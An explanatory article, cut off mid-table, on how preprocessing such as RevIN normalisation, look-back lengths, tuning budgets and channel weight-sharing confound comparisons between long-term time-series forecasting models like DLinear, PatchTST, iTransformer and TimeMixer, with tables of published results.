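# Fair comparison in deep-learning benchmarks: how preprocessing, tuning budgets, early stopping and shared test sets can produce false gains

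## What does it mean for a comparison between two models to be fair?

A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed task and scoring method. Researchers who propose a new deep-learning model usually test it on several benchmarks and report its scores beside those of existing methods, called baselines. If the new model has the lowest error in most of these comparisons, they conclude that its design is an improvement. "Design" here generally means the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that turns an input into a prediction.

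The score depends on how the model was trained as well as on its architecture. Training adjusts the model's weights (often millions of numbers) until its outputs fit a set of examples. The training recipe consists of how the developers prepared the data, which optimizer they used to adjust the weights and with what settings, how long they trained, and what rule they used to decide when to stop. Two teams can train the same architecture with different recipes and publish quite different errors for it.

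Many parts of a recipe are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training, whereas the weights are learned during training. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size as examples, and note that a modern model can have dozens. They also list the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, so architecture and recipe overlap. An architecture's name usually covers a family of networks, so someone still has to choose the size. Repeated runs of the same recipe also end with slightly different scores, because training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices.

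Researchers split the data into three sets so that they don't make these choices using the data that produces the final score. They fit the weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. They use the test set only to compute the reported score.

### A confound in four numbers

Suppose we want to compare an old model with a new one, and either can be used with a preprocessing step called normalisation. The errors below are invented, and lower is better.

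| | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| New model | 0.490 | 0.415 |

The new model's developers train it with normalisation. For the baseline they take the old model as they found it, without. They report an improvement of 0.085, and the arithmetic is correct. But the improvement has two parts:

0.500 − 0.415 = (0.500 − 0.420) + (0.420 − 0.415) = 0.080 + 0.005

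Adding normalisation to the old model would have produced 0.080 of the gain without a new architecture. The new architecture accounts for the remaining 0.005, about 6% of the reported gain. Normalisation is a confound here, meaning a difference between the compared models that affects the score but isn't the difference credited with the gain.

One can also split the sum in the other order, changing the architecture first (0.010) and then adding normalisation (0.075). The architecture adds slightly more without normalisation than with it, so its contribution depends on the recipe. Here 0.005 is the more useful figure, because normalisation helps both models and nobody would leave it off. A defender of the old model could use the same four numbers to publish the opposite result, 0.420 against 0.490, by normalising only the old model. One extra run, of the old model with normalisation, would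 show how much the new architecture adds when both models are normalised.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits in their field, one of which was failing to identify where a gain came from. Their main example was a retest in which Melis and colleagues found that better hyperparameter tuning explained a series of improvements that earlier papers had credited to new architectures. When the models were compared on equal terms, the plain LSTM, a recurrent network that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. Sculley and colleagues, also in 2018, warned that empirical rigour might not have kept up with the pace of new results. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 were still documenting forecasting papers that misidentified the source of their gains.

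### The main case: long-term forecasting

Long-term time-series forecasting means predicting hundreds of future values of a series from its past values. The series usually has several channels, such as the electricity use of 321 customers, with one channel per customer. For each channel, the model receives a look-back window of L past values and returns the next H values, where H is the horizon.

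Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, set out the usual procedure. Researchers cut examples from one long recording by sliding a window along it one step at a time, so that neighbouring examples are almost identical. They split the recording by date, with the earliest part for training and the latest for testing. They then standardise each channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training part. They train the model to minimise mean squared error (MSE) and keep the version with the best validation score. For one test window with C channels, the error is

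MSE = (1 / CH) · Σ (forecast − actual value)²

with the sum running over all channels and all H future steps. The reported score is the average over all test windows, often averaged again over four horizons: 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace this protocol to Informer, a forecasting model from 2021 whose developers fixed the horizons and metrics that later papers copied.

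Because the data are standardised, a forecast that always returned each channel's training average would have an MSE of exactly 1 on the training data. On the dataset ETTh1 at horizon 96, Ait Yahia and colleagues got an MSE of 0.512 by repeating the previous day and 0.373 with ordinary linear regression. The gaps between rival neural networks are much smaller. In a table that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto use to illustrate current reporting, three methods from 2025 score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset at horizon 96. A recipe change that shifted one method's score by 0.01 would be enough to reorder them.

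Most papers draw on some or all of the nine datasets that Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities, recorded more often | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
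| Weather | Meteorological readings from Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| Illness (ILI) | Influenza-like illness in the United States | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

Four of the nine are ETT datasets, which all come from electricity transformers, so a method that happens to suit that equipment has an advantage on almost half the datasets. Some of the datasets are also small. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024), ETTh1 has 8,033 training windows, 2,785 validation windows and 2,785 test windows, while Illness has 69, 2 and 98. Anyone who tunes hyperparameters on that version of Illness is comparing them on only two validation windows,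 which overlap heavily.

Four models come up repeatedly. Two are Transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. Attention updates each piece of the input (a token) using information from the others, according to learned weights.

- DLinear, from Zeng and colleagues, splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results.
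- PatchTST, which Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, is a Transformer whose tokens are short segments of a single channel. It forecasts each channel from its own past, with the same weights for all.
- iTransformer turns the whole window of a channel into one token, so that its attention runs between channels and not along time, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains.
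- TimeMixer has no attention. It uses small fully connected networks to combine versions of the series at several time resolutions.

Four models for long-term time series forecasting each beat most earlier models, according to their developers. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested all four and a fifth in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, and found that none was best overall.

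Two models with different architectures can still represent the same functions. Ait Yahia and colleagues point out that the moving average in DLinear is a linear operation, so the model's two layers combine algebraically into one matrix. DLinear can therefore represent exactly the same forecasts as a single linear layer. Yet in the 2022 results of Zeng and colleagues, on Exchange at horizon 720, the single layer has an MSE of 0.964 and DLinear has 0.643. This gap must come from training.

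Confounds like the invented one also turn up in these models. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, noticed that the code of TimeMixer gives each channel a few weights of its own, while iTransformer shares all its weights. They trained both models both ways on Electricity at horizon 96:

| | All weights shared | Some weights per channel |
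|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 |

TimeMixer is ahead, 0.151 to 0.154, when each model is run as its developers built it. But iTransformer is ahead within each column, by 0.026 in one and 0.012 in the other. The scores varied by only about 0.001 across three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reversal comes from a detail that, according to Moretti and colleagues, readers can often find only in the code.

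### Three meanings of "A beats B"

People who write "A beats B" may be making any of three kinds of claim. Keeping everything except the architecture equal makes the comparison fair for only one of them.

People who say that model A beats model B may mean that A has the lower error under one fixed recipe, with the same look-back window, preprocessing, optimizer and so on for both. This same-recipe claim holds only for that recipe. They may mean that A at its best beats B at its best after an equal tuning budget, measured by the number of configurations tried or the computing time used to search for good hyperparameters. The two final recipes can then differ a great deal, but they must be chosen on validation scores. Or they may mean that A does better than B as people actually use them, with default settings and whatever preprocessing comes in each package.

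In the invented example, the same-recipe gain is 0.010 without normalisation and 0.005 with it. The best-against-best gain is 0.005 if the search includes turning normalisation on. The as-used gain is 0.085, which is what somebody would get by replacing one package with the other and changing nothing else. It would be a mistake to attribute that gain to the architecture.

The dispute over DLinear was about the difference between same-recipe and best-against-best comparisons. Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models a look-back of 336 steps and the Transformers 96. As a same-recipe comparison this is unequal, since one side had three and a half times as much history. They chose these lengths to compare each kind of model at its best. They had tried twelve look-back lengths from 24 to 720, and the linear models improved with longer input while the Transformers of the time stayed level or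 got worse. That is a sensible but partial defence of a best-against-best claim, because the search covered little besides the look-back on the Transformer side. Those models otherwise ran with default hyperparameters, and the scores for four of the five came from an earlier paper.

Results that Nie and colleagues published later in 2022 show that the look-back alone can change which model wins. On Traffic at horizon 96, an early form of PatchTST, without the segments, had an MSE of 0.518 with a look-back of 96 and 0.397 with 336. DLinear scored 0.410 with 336. This Transformer therefore loses badly to DLinear if each gets the look-back that Zeng and colleagues assigned to its type, but wins narrowly if both get 336. For their main results, Nie and colleagues reran three older Transformers at six look-back lengths and kept the best score of each, which is more than most authors do for their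 baselines. They also offered a 336-step version of PatchTST as the fair comparison with DLinear. That made the look-back equal, but, as in the invented example, the preprocessing still differed, because PatchTST rescales every input window by its own mean and standard deviation and DLinear does not.

Giving every model the same settings can be just as unfair. Several later papers gave every model a look-back of 96 to make the comparison fair. Brigato and colleagues object that this put DLinear at a known disadvantage, because its developers had already reported that it does poorly on short inputs. DLinear's published error on Weather at horizon 96 is about 0.196 under these common settings and 0.176 after a search that includes the look-back. A comparison that uses the first figure provides evidence about forecasting from 96 steps, but little about which model is better.

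The TimeMixer paper deserves credit for reporting both kinds of test. Brigato and colleagues found that TimeMixer had the lowest MSE in 93.8% of cases when all models shared one set of hyperparameters, and in 81.2% when each had its own search. It still won most cases, but some of its lead had depended on the shared settings, and most of the cases it lost went to PatchTST.

Researchers testing a pure same-recipe claim can sometimes eliminate most of the recipe. Ait Yahia and colleagues, who complain that published comparisons mix architectures, optimizers and tuning budgets, compared several kinds of linear forecaster by solving for the best weights directly. This removes the learning rate, seed and stopping rule, and leaves only one training setting, the strength of a penalty on large weights. They chose that setting for each model on the validation set, from the same six values. On ETTh1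 at horizon 720, a forecaster with 900 weights, which applies one small set of weights at every hour of the day, reached an MSE of 0.426, compared with 0.434 for an unrestricted linear map with 518,400 weights. A lucky training run cannot explain the small model's result. However, the method works only for linear models, and PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer all need ordinary training.

An engineer choosing software may want to compare models as they would be used, counting running time as well as error. Zeng and colleagues measured 0.4 milliseconds per forecast for DLinear on the Electricity dataset at horizon 720, and 40.5 milliseconds for FEDformer, the strongest of the older Transformers in their tests. Default settings are a reasonable basis for this kind of comparison if the engineer would actually run the models with them.

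## How much of a forecasting gain can come from normalising each input?

PatchTST rescales each input window, and DLinear does not. Kim and colleagues published this operation in 2022 as reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. It changes only a forecasting model's input and output, so developers can add it to most architectures with a few lines of code. The gain from RevIN is almost zero on some benchmark datasets and larger than the gap between a Transformer and a linear model on others.

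### How RevIN works

RevIN comes on top of the usual standardisation of each channel. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, break it into five steps. For one channel with a look-back window x₁, …, x_L:

1. Normalise the window: z_t = (x_t − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/L) Σ x_t and σ² = (1/L) Σ (x_t − μ)². (Some versions divide by L − 1.)
2. Apply a learned scale a and shift c, which are the same for every window: u_t = a·z_t + c. This step is optional.
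3. Run the forecasting model on the result: v = f(u).
4. Undo the learned scale and shift: w = (v − c) / a.
5. Restore the window's own level and spread: forecast = σ·w + μ.

Here are two windows from a series that rises by 2 at each step, without the optional steps:

| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 200, 202, 204, 206 |
| μ and σ | 103 and 2.236 | 203 and 2.236 |
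| Normalised input | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |
| Model output | 2.236, 3.130 | 2.236, 3.130 |
| Forecast | 108, 110 | 208, 210 |

The model receives and returns the same numbers in both cases. Only the last step puts the forecasts at different levels. A steeper window, (100, 110, 120, 130), would also give the same input, and the last step would turn the same output into 140 and 150.

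RevIN helps when the level of a series drifts. Suppose a linear model without RevIN is trained on windows near 100 and learns to forecast the next value as 0.9 × the last value + 12.6. After 106 it forecasts 108.0, which is correct. Its forecasts are within 0.4 of the truth for any last value between 102 and 110, so its training error is small. Then the series drifts up to 200. After 206 the same rule forecasts 198, but the true next value is 208. With RevIN, a rule that works near 100 also works near 200. The test set comes last in the recording, so a long drift will put it at a different level from the training data.

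### What normalisation does to a linear model

Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, worked out exactly which forecasts a linear model can still make once RevIN is around it. A linear layer forecasts one future value as Σ w_j x_j + b. With normalisation, this becomes

forecast = μ + σ · [ Σ w_j (x_j − μ)/σ + b ] = μ + Σ w_j (x_j − μ) + σb

The σ cancels everywhere except where it multiplies the constant b. Since μ is the average of the inputs, the total weight on x_j is w_j + (1 − Σw)/L. These weights always sum to 1 over the window.

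The rule in the drift example had a total weight of 0.9. On a four-step window, RevIN would spread the missing 0.1 evenly, giving weights of 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.925. Raising the whole window by 100 would then raise the forecast by 100. A plain linear layer could also have learned weights that sum to 1, so the only new thing RevIN lets it represent is a constant that grows with the spread of the window. RevIN does exclude rules that go wrong when the level moves. Toner and Darlow also proved that a linear model with RevIN can represent the same forecasts with or without the learned scale and shift.

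They then solved for the best weights directly, without a training run. At horizon 720 the MSEs were:

| Dataset | Linear regression | With instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.380 |
| ETTm1 | 0.413 | 0.415 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | 0.349 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | 0.448 |
| Weather | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Exchange | 1.392 | 0.992 |

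Normalisation cuts the error on ETTh2 by 58%. On ETTm1, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, it raises or lowers the error by 0.006 at most. The effect on Exchange is less clear, because its direction depends on how one fits the weights. When Toner and Darlow trained a plain linear layer on Exchange by gradient descent, its error was 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, while the version with RevIN had an error of 0.948.

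### One linear layer against PatchTST

Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, warned that comparing a method that uses RevIN with one that doesn't may be unfair. They built a baseline called RLinear out of RevIN and a single linear layer. They also made a version of PatchTST in which they froze the feature extractor (the attention part) at its random initial weights and trained only what was left, including the linear layer that produces the forecast. With a look-back and horizon of 336, the MSEs were:

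| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLinear | 0.420 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.273 |
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.331 | 0.366 | 0.276 |
| PatchTST, frozen extractor | 0.429 | 0.328 | 0.371 | 0.280 |

Training the attention layers changed the error by at most 0.005 and slightly increased it on two of the four datasets. Li and colleagues ran each test three times but did not report the spread, so one should conclude only that the three rows are close, not rank them. TimesNet, a convolutional model, had a much higher error on ETTh1 with a trained extractor (0.493) than with a random one (0.428), probably because it overfitted a small training set.

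Their results also allow the four-number calculation to be done with real data, because DLinear is in effect a plain linear layer without RevIN. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, with a look-back of 336 for all models, DLinear scores 0.605, PatchTST 0.379 and RLinear 0.372. PatchTST improves on DLinear by 0.226, and RLinear, a linear layer with RevIN, improves on it by 0.233. But on Electricity at horizon 96, DLinear and RLinear both score 0.140 and PatchTST scores 0.133, so RevIN explains none of PatchTST's 0.007 advantage.

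Li and colleagues note an exception for datasets with many channels, such as Electricity, where RLinear falls behind. On Weather at horizon 96, its error is 0.175, against 0.155 for PatchTST. They attribute this to using a single set of weights for channels with different cycles. When they gave each channel its own linear layer, the error fell to 0.146 on Weather and 0.134 on Electricity.

The models in these results are now dated, but linear forecasters have kept up on the smaller datasets. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, combined a linear layer with slightly weakened RevIN and some tuning for each channel. With a look-back of 96, this model had an average error of 0.444 on ETTh1, compared with 0.446 for the best published result in their comparison. On Traffic, which has the most channels, their best model used a small nonlinear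 network instead of the linear layer and still did worse than iTransformer, with an error of 0.465 compared with 0.428.

### The same models with and without RevIN

Li and colleagues added RevIN to the linear side only, since PatchTST already had it. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *ProbTS*, a benchmarking toolkit, ran each model both ways. On ETTh1 at horizon 720 they obtained these normalised mean absolute errors, where lower is again better:

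| | Without RevIN | With RevIN |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.445 | 0.388 |
| PatchTST | 0.465 | 0.391 |
| iTransformer | 0.517 | 0.390 |

DLinear has the lowest error in each column, but its lead in the right-hand column is only 0.002. That is too small to mean much, so the three models can be treated as level on this task once all of them have RevIN. With default settings, both Transformers beat DLinear by more than 0.05 (0.391 and 0.390 against 0.445) because they run with RevIN and DLinear runs without it.

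### A controlled test with PatchTST

Berthelier and colleagues changed only the normalisation. They trained PatchTST with the same architecture, optimizer and learning rate for 1,200 epochs each time, and averaged the results over five seeds, except for two Traffic settings where they had the resources for only one. The test windows came from later dates and from customers or sensors absent from the training data. Their "standard normalisation" subtracts a single mean and divides by a single standard deviation, both computed over the entire training set.

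With a look-back of 504 steps and a horizon of 24, the MSEs were as follows. The scale differs from the usual benchmark tables.

| | None | Standard | RevIN | RevIN, loss on normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60.82 | 22.32 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Traffic | 19.60 | 6.02 | 6.77 | 6.72 |

Over all fifteen settings, including a synthetic dataset, they report an average improvement over no normalisation of about 71% for RevIN and 7% for standard normalisation. The 7% must be a mistake, because the fifteen rows of their own table average about 51%. With that correction, RevIN still leads on average, but by about 20 percentage points rather than 64. For customers and sensors that were in the training data, they report improvements of 71% for RevIN and 62% for standard normalisation.

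Benchmark code standardises the data before any model receives them, so 71% is not an estimate of the confound in ordinary benchmark tables either. Without any normalisation, PatchTST failed to converge on Electricity. The comparison with standard normalisation is closer to the usual situation, but it probably exaggerates the gain on Electricity too. It uses one mean and one standard deviation for all customers, which leaves large and small consumers on very different scales. The benchmarks avoid this by standardising each customer separately.

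The learned scale and shift made no difference to the average improvement, which was 71.29% with or without them. What Toner and Darlow proved for linear models therefore also held in practice for this Transformer. The choice of where to compute the training loss mattered more. On Electricity, computing it on the normalised forecast, before the last step, instead of on the restored forecast reduced the test error from 0.92 to 0.52. Two teams could both describe their model as "PatchTST with RevIN" and report test errors that far apart.

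### When normalisation hurts

On Traffic, RevIN did worse than standard normalisation in all four settings, by 12% to 18%. Berthelier and colleagues repeated the test with DLinear and found the same pattern. They suggest that Traffic drifts so little that RevIN has hardly anything to correct. As evidence, they report that RevIN increased the distance between the training and test inputs from 0.32 to 0.92. This evidence is weak, because standard normalisation increased the distance more, to 1.39, yet gave lower forecasting errors.

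Zhang and colleagues also found that RevIN raised the error of a GRU, a type of recurrent network, from 0.299 to 0.423 on Traffic at horizon 720. But normalisation made no difference on Traffic in Toner and Darlow's linear regressions, so we can't conclude that RevIN hurts every model on this dataset.

Normalisation can harm a forecast by removing the level of the input when the model needs it. Berthelier and colleagues describe this for a signal that saturates. In the worked example, suppose the sensor in window B cannot record values above 206. The right forecast for B is then 206, 206, while the right forecast for A is still 108, 110. A model with RevIN cannot produce both, because the two windows are identical after normalisation.

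Outliers can also cause normalisation to magnify the model's errors. If a faulty reading turns window A into (100, 102, 1000, 106), its mean rises from 103 to 327 and its standard deviation from 2.2 to 389. An error of 0.1 in the model's output then becomes an error of 39 in the forecast. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) attribute a large loss of accuracy on Electricity to outliers. Adding RevIN to DLinear raised the MSE at horizon 96 from 13.3 to 104.0, and replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a median-based measure of spread lowered it to 12.9. Even without RevIN, their errors on this dataset are about 100 times those in other papers, so they must have prepared the data differently. Their result is evidence that RevIN can fail badly, but not that it does so on the usual benchmark.

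In May 2026, Yu and colleagues tested partial normalisation. They introduced a strength s between 0 and 1 and computed (x − s·μ) / σ^s, so that 0 means no instance normalisation and 1 means full RevIN. Averaged over four horizons, the MSEs were:

| Dataset | None | s = 0.95 | s = 0.99 | Full RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| ETTh2 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
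| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| ETTm2 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Weather | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| Exchange | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.355 |
| Traffic | 0.520 | 0.481 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.194 |
| Solar | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.256 |

Full RevIN reduces the error on ETTh2 by about a fifth but increases it by about as much on Exchange. It also helps on Traffic here, contrary to the results of Berthelier and colleagues. The smaller differences are less reliable because Yu and colleagues used a single seed. On ETTm2, for example, a strength of 0.95 does worse than either no normalisation or full RevIN, which is odd if changing the strength trades stability against information smoothly. They also identified the best column by its test error, so the table is good evidence that the best strength varies but doesn't show whether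 anyone could have picked it beforehand.

The best type of normalisation for a dataset may not be fixed either. NLinear, another linear model from Zeng and colleagues, subtracts the last value of the window instead of the mean and doesn't divide by anything. *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that NLinear beat RLinear on ETTh2 and Exchange, but Toner and Darlow had found RLinear better on both datasets at all four horizons.

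### Is normalisation part of the method?

A developer accused of an unfair comparison can reasonably reply that normalisation is part of the model if the claim is about models as people use them. *AWEMixer* (2025), for instance, presents RevIN as the first stage of its forecasting pipeline, so anyone who uses the model as described also uses RevIN. But this reply doesn't support a claim that the new architecture forecasts better, because RevIN came from an earlier paper and can be added to the baselines just as well.

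The results of Yu and colleagues on ETTh2 show how the credit can divide. Their final model scores 0.372, and their table gives 0.559 for DLinear, a figure they copied from an earlier paper. On this dataset their model begins as a single linear layer, so before normalisation it can represent the same forecasts as DLinear. It scores 0.480 without instance normalisation, 0.373 with s = 0.99, and 0.372 after the extra training stages that give the paper its title:

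0.559 − 0.372 = 0.079 + 0.107 + 0.001

The 0.079 gap is between two linear models without instance normalisation, so it must come from differences in training. Normalisation contributes 0.107 and the extra stages 0.001. ETTh2 is an unfavourable case for the method; on Weather, the extra stages lower the error from 0.263 to 0.246. The paper also proposed partial normalisation, so it deserves some credit for it, although full RevIN would have reached an error of 0.377.

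The developer's reply is stronger when an architecture depends on normalisation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing RevIN worsened iTransformer's results by 0.127 and DLinear's by only 0.057. A comparison without normalisation would test iTransformer in a way its developers never intended.

If researchers want to credit an architecture for a gain, they should normally give every model RevIN, provided that it helps the baselines too. All the models should use the same version, including the same choice of where to compute the loss. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) added RevIN to every model it tested to keep the normalisation consistent.

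Removing RevIN from every model is useful for narrower questions, such as whether an architecture can cope with drifting levels on its own or use the level when a sensor saturates. Without RevIN, DLinear beats PatchTST, 0.445 to 0.465, so it copes better with drift on its own. That matters little to someone choosing a forecaster for ETTh1, who would turn normalisation on.

Normalisation should be tuned as a hyperparameter when the claim is about each model at its best. This is safest on Exchange, Solar and Traffic, where RevIN helps in some tests and hurts in others. Every model, old or new, should get the same options (no instance normalisation, subtracting the last value, full RevIN, perhaps a partial strength), and the option with the best validation score should be used. Trying all four takes four times as much compute as trying one. Fu and Yang tried to avoid this search by choosing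 the normalisation for each dataset from a statistic of how often the series changes abruptly. Their rule assigned RevIN to Electricity, where it failed, and had the worst average rank of the five methods they compared. Choosing by validation score can also fail when the level of a series shifts only after the validation period, because the validation data then contain no sign that RevIN is needed.

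To test a new normalisation, researchers should keep the architecture fixed and change only the normalisation, as Berthelier and colleagues did. If the architecture is also new, they should test all four combinations of the old and new normalisations and architectures.

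## How does the handling of channels and extra inputs change the ranking?

Models with the same normalisation can still differ in how they handle channels and extra inputs. Developers decide whether all channels share one set of weights, whether the forecast for one channel can use the past of the others, and whether the model also receives the date and time. Papers often treat these decisions as implementation details, but each can change a model's error by more than the difference in error between two competing architectures.

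### Four designs

In the table below, x_i is the look-back window of channel i and ŷ_i is its forecast. X and Ŷ are the windows and forecasts of all channels together, and f is the model, with weights θ. The last column gives the number of weights, excluding bias terms, in a linear model for the 321 channels of Electricity with a look-back and horizon of 96 steps each.

| Design | Equation | Weights in a linear model |
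|---|---|---|
| Joint | Ŷ = f(X; θ) | (321 × 96)² ≈ 950 million |
| Global | ŷ_i = f(x_i; θ) | 96 × 96 = 9,216 |
| Local | ŷ_i = f(x_i; θ_i) | 321 × 9,216 ≈ 2.96 million |
| Hybrid | ŷ_i = f(x_i; θ, φ_i) | 9,216 plus a few per channel |

A joint model takes in all channels and forecasts them together. A global model forecasts each channel from its own past, using the same weights for every channel. A local design uses a separate model for each channel. A hybrid model shares most of its weights but has a few parameters φ_i for each channel, often a short learned vector that it receives as an extra input. In forecasting papers, a "channel-independent" model such as PatchTST is usually a global one. iTransformer shares its weights like a global model, but its attention lets the forecast for one channel draw on the others, so it doesn't fit any of these categories exactly.

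The joint model has far too many weights for the data. Each value it forecasts depends on 30,816 weights, but the usual split of Electricity leaves only about 18,000 training windows. The model can therefore match the training data perfectly and still forecast badly. The global model uses 96 weights for each forecast value, and every window supplies 321 examples, or about 5.8 million in total, though many are nearly identical.

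In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) trained seven older algorithms, from a linear model to Informer, both jointly and with weights shared across channels. Sharing reduced the error by at least 20% on average for almost all of them, and by more than 30% for Informer. They concluded that some recent methods owed their success mainly to this choice, and gave the linear models of Zeng and colleagues as their example. Those models shared weights, while the Transformers they beat were trained jointly, so channel handling confounded that comparison, as did the unequal look-back lengths.

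Han and colleagues attribute this to data drift. A linear model learns from autocorrelations, the correlations between a series and its own earlier values. When channels share weights, only the average of their autocorrelations matters, and this average changes less between the training and test periods than the autocorrelations of most single channels.

### When should channels share weights?

Sharing weights across channels can work badly when the channels behave differently. Suppose the next value is 0.9 times the last value in one channel and 0.1 times the last value in another. If both channels vary equally, a linear model with one shared weight will learn a weight of 0.5, which fits neither channel.

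A more flexible model can avoid this compromise if it can distinguish the channels. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that a single function can reproduce any set of forecasts from separately fitted models, as long as its input is the whole of each series. The function can use any difference between two series to forecast them differently, and identical series would get the same forecast from separate fitting too.

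They also compared how easily the two designs overfit. The global design chooses one function for all K series from a set of M candidates, which gives M possibilities. The local design chooses a function separately for each series, which gives M^K. The standard bound on the gap between training error and error on new data grows with the square root of the logarithm of this number, and the logarithm is K times as large for the local design. A global model can therefore be much more complex than each local model without a larger risk of overfitting. The bound assumes independent examples, which forecasting windows are not, so it explains why sharing helps but not by how much.

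The proof that one function is enough does not cover short windows. Two electricity customers may have used the same amount in each of the last 96 hours but have different habits at weekends. A global model has to give both the same forecast, while a hybrid model can give them different ones because its per-channel parameters identify the customer.

### Adding per-channel parameters

Moretti, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*, changed one of these choices at a time on four datasets, averaging three runs for each result. They first ran four models with all weights shared and again with some parameters per channel, keeping the other hyperparameters the same. One was a plain Transformer that they built for comparison. Another was Crossformer, a Transformer from 2023 with attention both along time and between channels. With a look-back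 and horizon of 96, per-channel parameters changed the MSEs as follows:

| | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0.151 → 0.136 | 0.177 → 0.153 | 0.392 → 0.417 | 0.205 → 0.196 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.164 → 0.154 | 0.512 → 0.540 | 0.166 → 0.177 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 → 0.151 | 0.178 → 0.164 | 0.463 → 0.464 | 0.367 → 0.366 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 → 0.139 | 0.170 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.435 | 0.197 → 0.189 |

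The extra parameters helped every model on Electricity and Weather. On Traffic, they made three models worse and did not change TimeMixer's performance. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since Traffic has the most channels and a shorter recording than Electricity, but Moretti and colleagues did not test this.

Crossformer, like TimeMixer, has per-channel parameters by default. TimeMixer and iTransformer swap places on Weather, as they do on Electricity. TimeMixer leads 0.164 to 0.170 when both models run as originally built, but iTransformer leads by 0.008 if both share all their weights and by 0.010 if neither does. The plain Transformer moves from third place on Weather to first.

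TimeMixer's per-channel parameters are part of its normalisation step. A learned scale and shift add nothing to a linear model with RevIN, but TimeMixer is nonlinear. Scaling and shifting each normalised channel by its own amounts allows later layers to distinguish channels by their level and spread. This is probably why such a small detail makes a difference of 0.029 on Electricity.

The difference between similar and dissimilar channels is clearer with linear models, which Moretti and colleagues fitted by least squares. With a look-back of 336 (96 on Solar), they got these MSEs:

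| | Weather | Electricity | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global linear model | 0.174 | 0.140 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| Local linear models | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.426 | 0.223 |

Separate weights for each channel help a lot on Weather, whose channels are different physical quantities such as temperature and humidity, but hurt on Traffic, whose channels all measure road occupancy. The local linear model had the lowest MSE on Weather (0.144) among ten models, including PatchTST and TimeMixer, although PatchTST had a lower mean absolute error.

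Making the linear model hybrid did not improve it. With a look-back of 96 on Weather, the hybrid version scored 0.196, compared with 0.195 for the global version and 0.161 for the local one. An extra input can only add a constant to a linear model's forecast, whereas in a neural network it can also change how the forecast responds to past values.

### Calendar inputs

A forecaster always knows the date and time of the step to be forecast, so there is nothing improper about giving a model the hour of the day or the day of the week. But if only one of two models receives these calendar inputs, they are a confound. iTransformer uses them by default, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not. Moretti and colleagues ran all four without and then with them:

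| | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.134 → 0.128 | 0.180 → 0.174 | 0.383 → 0.355 | 0.225 → 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 → 0.154 | 0.176 → 0.170 | 0.444 → 0.409 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
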